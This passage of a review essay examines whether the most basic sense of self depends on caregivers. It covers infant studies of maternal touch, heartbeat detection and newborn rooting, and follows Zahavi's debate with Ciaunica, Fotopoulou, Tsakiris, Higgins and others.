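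About a week later, the infants watched their own faces on a screen while an experimenter brushed their left cheek. The video was sometimes live, so that they saw and felt the brush together, and sometimes delayed by three seconds. A cap with light sensors tracked blood oxygen over the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region at the side of the brain that helps to combine the senses. Many infants fussed, looked away or gave poor signals. Of the 98 who came to this session, 54 provided usable data from the right side of the brain, and 41 had every measure needed for the final analysis.

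Kollakowski and colleagues expected more activity during the live video, as an earlier infant study had found, but on the right side they found more during the delayed video. They interpret the extra activity as a prediction error, because the baby feels the brush and expects to see it but doesn't. On this reading, a large difference in activity between the two videos is a sign of a more developed bodily self.

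They then tried to predict each infant's difference score (activity during the live video minus activity during the delayed one). The average score was −0.15 micromoles.

| Predictor | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| All touch, per percentage point of time | 0.0062 | 0.01 |
| Sensitivity, per point on a seven-point scale | 0.138 | 0.02 |
| Affective touch, per percentage point of time | −0.0049 | 0.54 |
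| Contingency | −0.130 | 0.61 |
| Infant's age | 0.0051 | 0.19 |

The estimate for all touch is larger than it looks because mothers differed widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. A baby whose mother touched it one standard deviation more than average would score about 0.17 higher, enough to cancel the average difference between the videos. The change came from a weaker response to the delayed video. So more touch, like more sensitivity, went with less differentiation between matching and mismatched signals, the opposite of what the theory seems to predict.

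Kollakowski and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that a mother's touch rarely coincides perfectly with what her baby sees, so a baby who is touched a lot may learn to accept looser matches. Three seconds is close to the longest delay that infants under six months can treat as a match, and the most-touched babies may not have noticed the delay. The second is that a sharply separate self is no advantage at five months, because a baby who does not fully distinguish other people's actions from its own might learn them more easily. In support, they cite an older finding that insecurely attached children recognised themselves in a mirror earlier than securely attached ones, perhaps because they had to rely on themselves sooner.

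Whether the result counts against the theory depends on how the brain signal is interpreted, and the researchers changed their interpretation after seeing the data. They had originally predicted that more touch would go with more brain activity for the live video relative to the delayed one, and the estimate is in that direction. It counted against the theory only once they took the response to the delayed video as the mark of a developed self. Either result would fit Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's account, in which close contact can both blur and sharpen the line between self and other.

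The result for affective touch is easier to overinterpret. The total already included affective touch, so the analysis tested only whether affective touch had an effect beyond that of touch in general. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this extra effect ran from −0.021 to 0.011, so it could be larger than the effect of touch in general, in either direction. The study observed little affective touch and included only 41 infants, so it could easily have missed such an effect. Still, the most relevant data do not support a special role for caresses.

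The direct result has other limits too. The study is correlational, and Kollakowski and colleagues suggest that mothers may touch a baby less if it already seems independent. Coders counted only contact with the hand, so they missed kisses and times when a baby leaned against its mother's body. The families were mostly white and middle-class. The brain task involved a person brushing the baby's cheek, so it may have measured a response to social contact as well as to the baby's own face.

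### Heartbeats

Two other studies from 2025 looked at how people sense signals from inside the body. *Constructing the minimal self*, a master's thesis by Gaisbacher (2025) at the University of Vienna, tested whether nine-month-olds detect their own heartbeat better if their mothers touch them more. The infants watched a cartoon cloud or star that bounced either in time with their heart or slightly faster or slower. Looking longer at one kind of bouncing would show that they could tell the two apart. Neither the total amount of touch nor the amount of affectionate touch predicted the difference in looking time.

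This null result is weak evidence. Only 22 of 59 pairs had usable data, and affectionate touch took up just 3 per cent of the time mothers and babies played. More seriously, the infants as a group showed no reliable preference for either kind of bouncing, so the task may not have measured heartbeat detection. Gaisbacher reports that another laboratory had the same trouble with a similar task. In some exploratory analyses, babies who received more affectionate touch during play without toys tended to look longer at the bouncing that matched their heartbeats, but this result was statistically significant only after she removed extreme values.

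Tanaka and Myowa (2025), in *The influence of affective touch on interoceptive and exteroceptive sensory integration*, had a more positive result. They analysed data from 33 of 45 Japanese infants aged five to nine months. An experimenter hidden under a table slowly brushed the baby's foot, two strokes at a time, whenever one stranger's face appeared on a screen, and did nothing when another stranger's face appeared. When the babies later saw both faces without any touch, their brains responded more strongly to their own heartbeats while they saw the face that had been paired with stroking. They had received only about eleven strokes in total.

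That is the best evidence so far that touch can link an infant's view of another person to signals from inside its own body. But Tanaka and Myowa compared touch with no touch rather than with fast touch, so the result does not isolate the effect of affective touch. Any tickle or tap might have made one face more memorable. The infants were also responding to someone else's face, and the study did not test whether the same strokes change how an infant perceives its own body.

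## Does the most basic self depend on other people, or does it come first?

Zahavi could accept every positive result from these experiments and still reject Ciaunica and Fotopoulou's conclusion. The experiments examine how people come to feel that a body is theirs. For-me-ness, the self that Zahavi defends, is present even in someone who mistakes a rubber hand for their own, because the mistaken feeling is still that person's feeling. In *Thin, Thinner, Thinnest* (2017), his reply in the same volume, he defended for-me-ness against their chapter.

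### Zahavi's thinnest self

In *The Interplay of Embodiment, Enaction, and Culture*, the introduction to the volume, Tewes, Durt and Fuchs report that Zahavi thought the debate had entered a new phase. Some of his earlier critics had denied that there is any self at all. Ciaunica, Fotopoulou and the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe, who wrote a neighbouring chapter, accept that there is a minimal self but argue that it forms between people. Ratcliffe argues that trauma can erode a basic trust in other people, and that someone who loses this trust may also lose the felt difference between, say, remembering something and imagining it.

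Zahavi's answer to both chapters is that for-me-ness is thinner than the self either one describes, and that any self people form together presupposes it. A mother's touch can change how a baby's experiences feel only if the baby has experiences, and those experiences are given to the baby, not to the mother.

Higgins (2018), in *The 'We' in 'Me'*, retells an example of Zahavi's that shows how little this self contains. Twins with exactly the same physical and psychological properties stare at the same wall. If one vanished, an observer might think the world had lost only a duplicate, but the vanished twin would disagree, because his experiences were given to him and not to his brother. For-me-ness makes this difference, and it has nothing to do with character, memories or feelings about the body, because the twins have all of these in common.

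One could object that a self this thin is hardly a self. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, a reply to other critics, Zahavi (2018) reports that some readers find his view close to the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self. He grants that much of that dispute is verbal, and he cares less about the label than about the claim that all experience is first-personal from the beginning. He asks critics to judge his claims by his own definition of self. On that definition, Ciaunica and Fotopoulou would have to show that for-me-ness itself depends on other people, and their argument about how infants organise bodily signals does not show this.

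Daly reached much the same verdict in her review of the volume. She agreed with Zahavi that the chapter's criticisms were misdirected and that some of its terms, such as "mentalization", were confusing. But she described the chapter's attention to the affective side of the minimal self as "a most promising avenue" and hoped that Ciaunica and Fotopoulou would work out their differences with Zahavi more carefully.

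Daly agrees with Zahavi only in part. She thinks the minimal self contains a "we" as well as an "I", without the two merging. She compares the "we" to the background of a picture, which is always there even when the viewer attends only to the figure. Zahavi, by contrast, argued in his post for The Brains Blog that the distinction between self and other comes before any "we" and survives within it. Daly's comparison works better for adults than for newborns. She describes the background as a sense of belonging to a species or a culture, and it is hard to see how a baby could have that in its first week.

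### An infant without caregivers

If other people make up part of the minimal self, then an infant without caregivers seems to have no minimal self, and so no experience. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris respond to this criticism in *Mentalizing homeostasis* and reject the implication. They believe that evolution gives every infant the capacity for a minimal, feeling consciousness, while development determines the particular quality of the infant's experiences. They add that an infant without caregivers is at risk of death, not of a "zombie-like" state.

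Suppose two babies are cold. One has a father who always comes with a blanket, and it has learned that cold passes. The other often waits a long time, and finds cold alarming from the first shiver. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris would say the babies' minimal selves differ. Zahavi would say that the cold feels different to each baby, but that for-me-ness is the same in both cases, since each baby feels its own cold.

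Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's answer therefore concedes Zahavi's point, although they present it as a clarification. They define an infant's minimal self as the quality of its experiences, and they note that Zahavi describes a thinner one. Because the two sides use the term differently, both can be right. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris can still claim that a parent influences what hunger and pain feel like to a child. That is a substantial claim, because many people would assume that a parent influences only what the child thinks about those feelings.

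Fotopoulou and Tsakiris could reply that every experience has some quality. That is probably true, but it would not show that having experiences at all depends on other people. Every voice has an accent, and people pick up their accents from others, but it does not follow that they get their voices from others.

### From survival to selfhood

Fotopoulou and Tsakiris also argue from the infant's need for care. They assume that the mind developed to serve the body's survival, and an infant survives only if someone looks after it. They therefore find it plausible that the infant's capacity for feeling developed to work in relation to its caregivers.

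That much is reasonable, but it does not make those people part of the infant's self. A newborn's sucking reflex evolved because mothers have nipples, and it would be useless without something to suck, but the nipple is not part of the reflex. A capacity's purpose can explain why it exists and why it works as it does without settling what it consists of.

A self may be possible without care, even though a newborn needs care to survive. A newborn whom nobody picks up may live for some hours, and Fotopoulou and Tsakiris accept that it would not be a zombie. It presumably feels cold before anyone has warmed it. If so, it has an experience with some quality before it receives any care after birth, and a defender of the chapter has to look for the influence of other people earlier, in the womb.

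The argument that other people partly constitute the most basic self would be stronger if the other person were part of the experience itself, as a second pianist is part of a duet, and not only a cause of it. Higgins tries to show that this happens.

### Neither comes first

Higgins accepts that all experience has for-me-ness, but he denies that for-me-ness is "ontogenetically more primitive", Zahavi's phrase for coming earlier in a person's development. He thinks for-me-ness and a relational self arise together, and neither derives from the other. He objects that the thinnest self, taken alone, is only a precondition that any conscious creature meets. Actual human consciousness belongs to a body that other people handle and move from the start.

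He draws the details from the philosopher Joel Krueger, who starts from the fact that newborns have little control over their attention. When a baby pauses during breastfeeding, its mother jiggles it, which prompts it to start again. Newborns also have little control over their emotions. An angry adult can breathe slowly or think about something pleasant, but a baby needs someone else to change its mood. When a mother repeatedly leans in to nuzzle her baby and draws back, the baby laughs and wriggles, and she adjusts her next move to its response, so they both shape the game, though she leads it.

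Higgins concludes that mother and baby sometimes share one and the same experience. He sums up early human experience as "what-it-is-like-for-me-through-you-ness". He expects the objection that mother and baby only have a close causal influence on each other, and he replies that they form one system. But two people can play a game together without sharing a single experience of playing it. The mother feels the baby's cheek against her nose and perhaps an ache in her back, while the baby feels her nose. Zahavi could agree that they play together and still insist that each has an experience the other lacks.

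Higgins is more convincing about timing. One thing can be a condition for another without coming before it. A coin must have a shape in order to be round, but it doesn't have a shape first and become round later. Similarly, for-me-ness could be a condition for a relational self even if no infant ever has one without the other. Zahavi can therefore still claim that a relational self depends on for-me-ness, but this argument gives him no reason to think that for-me-ness comes earlier in time.

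Zahavi still holds that the minimal self is not social, and he discusses this view again in *Group-identification, collectivism, and perspectival autonomy* (2023). Bower, in *Sociality and the minimal self*, replies that an asocial minimal self makes the unity of the self hard to understand. If someone hears rain while drinking coffee, for example, something must make the sound and the taste belong to one subject. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, Zahavi had already proposed that many changing experiences can share a single first-person character. This may describe the unity more than it explains it, but it isn't obvious that appealing to other people would explain it any better, since an infant's own body is present more constantly than its caregivers are.

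Bower also argues that Zahavi defines the social too narrowly. This objection matters more for Ciaunica and Fotopoulou, because in their account the infant depends on other people long before it could think of itself as a member of a group.

### The caregiver's body and mind

In *Social regulation of allostasis*, a commentary published with Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's paper, Atzil and Barrett (2017) support the idea that social care shapes even basic feelings. They would replace homeostasis with allostasis, in which the brain anticipates the body's needs rather than waiting for something to go wrong. When a person stands up, for instance, blood pressure has to change in time or the person faints. Infants cannot manage most of this regulation alone. Atzil and Barrett think infants learn a concept of "caretaker" because the same person keeps appearing when their bodies return to balance.

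They therefore doubt that the brain has a special system for social touch. Touch may activate the insula because the infant has learned that it predicts warmth, food or relief. If they are right, touch matters because of what it predicts, and a familiar voice or smell could come to predict the same things. That would support the chapter's claim that the self depends on other people, but weaken its claim that touch has a special role.

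Atzil and Barrett also think that the caregiver's mind matters, not just the body. Mothers with postpartum depression often look after their babies physically but are less attuned to them, and the children's social, emotional and cognitive development tends to differ. This is relevant to how well children develop, but it is little evidence about the minimal self, because Fotopoulou and Tsakiris already allow that an inattentive parent can give enough physical care for one to form. Depressed mothers may also hold and stroke their babies differently, in which case the comparison does not separate the effects of attunement from those of touch.

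### What newborns can already do

Zahavi and Rochat (2017), in *Embodied mentalization and selfhood*, ask whether Fotopoulou and Tsakiris pay enough attention to development and to how self-awareness and relations with others influence each other. Rochat, a developmental psychologist, had reason to raise this question because he had reported evidence twenty years earlier that babies distinguish their own touch from someone else's almost from birth.

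In *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates* (1997), Rochat and Hespos observed 5 newborns and 11 four-week-olds. They counted how often the babies rooted, meaning that they turned towards a touch with their mouths open, as if to feed. They compared rooting when a baby's own hand happened to touch its cheek with rooting when an experimenter touched the cheek with an index finger. Newborns rooted more in response to the experimenter's finger, while four-week-olds rooted more in response to their own hand.

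Rochat and Hespos took this as evidence of an innate ability to tell self-caused touch from external touch. Five newborns is a very small sample, and the reversal needs an explanation. Rochat and Hespos suggest that babies acquire new goals as they learn. For example, a four-week-old with a hand on its cheek may be trying to get the hand into its mouth. But babies in both age groups responded differently to the two kinds of touch.

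The result is awkward for the claim that infants need contact with others to organise their bodily signals, because a caregiver has had little time to teach a newborn anything. But the result does not establish that newborns have a sense of self. A baby that touches its own cheek has just moved its arm, so a simple mechanism that weakens the response to self-produced touch could explain the newborns' behaviour. The experiment also does not bear directly on Zahavi's thinnest self, which does not require a baby to tell self-produced touch from other touch.

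### Before birth

Ciaunica has since moved the starting point of her argument back to pregnancy, first with Laura Crucianelli in 2019. Ciaunica, Constant and colleagues (2021), including Fotopoulou, then developed the idea in *The First Prior*. A "prior" is an expectation that the brain brings to new signals. They reason that if earlier experience shapes all perception, anyone explaining perception has to ask where the earliest expectations come from. They locate the source in the womb, where a fetus regulates its bodily states and builds its first model of itself and the world "literally through others' bodies".

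This argument is a good reply to the objection based on the newborn experiment, because a baby that can tell its own touch from someone else's on its first day has already had months of practice in the womb. It also applies to a newborn whom nobody picks up, since that baby too has shared its mother's body.

The 2017 chapter emphasised skin-to-skin contact, which a parent can give or withhold. Extending the claim to the supply of warmth and nutrients in the womb, which is part of every pregnancy, makes it broader, and evidence about caresses does little to support it. The broader claim is also in some tension with Atzil and Barrett's account of the newborn brain. They cite imaging studies suggesting that babies have the networks for sensing at birth, but that the networks for integrating information and predicting develop afterwards. A fetus might still form simple expectations, but probably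 not a rich model of itself.

Delafield-Butt and Ciaunica (2024), in *Sensorimotor foundations of self consciousness in utero*, argue that a theory of self-consciousness should begin in the womb, though they acknowledge that awareness is hard to detect at its origin. In Zahavi's sense, a fetus has no self before it has any experience, even though its mother's body is already shaping it. Once it has experience, it has for-me-ness by definition. Pregnancy therefore undermines the picture of an individual who exists first and meets others later, but it does not affect Zahavi's claim about the conditions for having a self.

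Whether the relation between a fetus and its mother is social depends on how "social" is defined. In the 2017 volume, Di Paolo and De Jaegher define social interaction as a pattern that arises between two parties when each keeps some autonomy and neither fully controls the pattern. *Pregnant Agencies* (2020) applies ideas from the same school to pregnancy and describes mother and fetus as active participants who affect each other through touch and movement. An exchange in which a fetus kicks, its mother rubs the spot, and the fetus moves again may meet Di Paolo and De Jaegher's definition.

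Bodily dependence alone should not make a relation social. A hen's warmth keeps the embryo in her egg alive, as an incubator can, and few people would call either relation social. A stricter definition would require at least one party to treat the other as someone. A pregnant woman can do this, but there is no good evidence that a fetus can. Zahavi's requirements for a "we" are stricter still, and include empathy and joint attention. Pregnancy is therefore better evidence that the bodily self begins in interaction with another body than that it begins in a relationship between two people.

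### Who has built on the chapter

Ciaunica and Fotopoulou wanted to make Zahavi's minimal self more social, as did Miriam Kyselo, who had criticised it in a review essay, *The minimal self needs a social update* (2016). Their chapter added touch to the argument, and several later writers have taken this up. Karczmarczyk (2025), in *Embodied Beginnings*, argues that affective touch gives infants their first experience of both themselves and others. Psychologists often study how infants come to share attention with an adult by looking at the same toy. Karczmarczyk points out that a caregiver attends to the infant's own body well before that, and sees in this an early "we-experience". Zahavi would presumably ask how the infant could register the caregiver's attention without already distinguishing the caregiver from itself.

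In developmental psychology, *The body comes first* cites Ciaunica and Crucianelli for the idea that mutual regulation between mother and infant supports the infant's perception of its own body. Kollakowski and colleagues, who tested the chapter's claim with five-month-olds, compared it with a rival theory from the psychologist Ann Bigelow. She argues that prompt responses matter more than touch because they train infants to notice when one event follows another. In an earlier study that fits her view, infants who got more frequent responses from their mothers looked longer at live video of their own legs than at delayed video.

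Solano Durán and Isaac (2026), in *Development of interoception*, write that the caregiver plays "a constitutive role" in the infant's emerging bodily self. But like Fotopoulou and Tsakiris, they also use causal terms. For example, they write that a mother's touch "calibrates" the infant's developing interoceptive systems.

*The fetus/infant - mother as a co-evolving dyadic system* (2026) describes the relation in terms of Friston's theory. It treats mother and child, before and after birth, as two predictive models that are coupled and develop together. The child's model includes a model of itself, which it needs to distinguish the sensations it causes from those it doesn't. This account gives the mother a large part in how the child's self develops but still treats mother and child as two selves, and Zahavi would have little reason to object to that.
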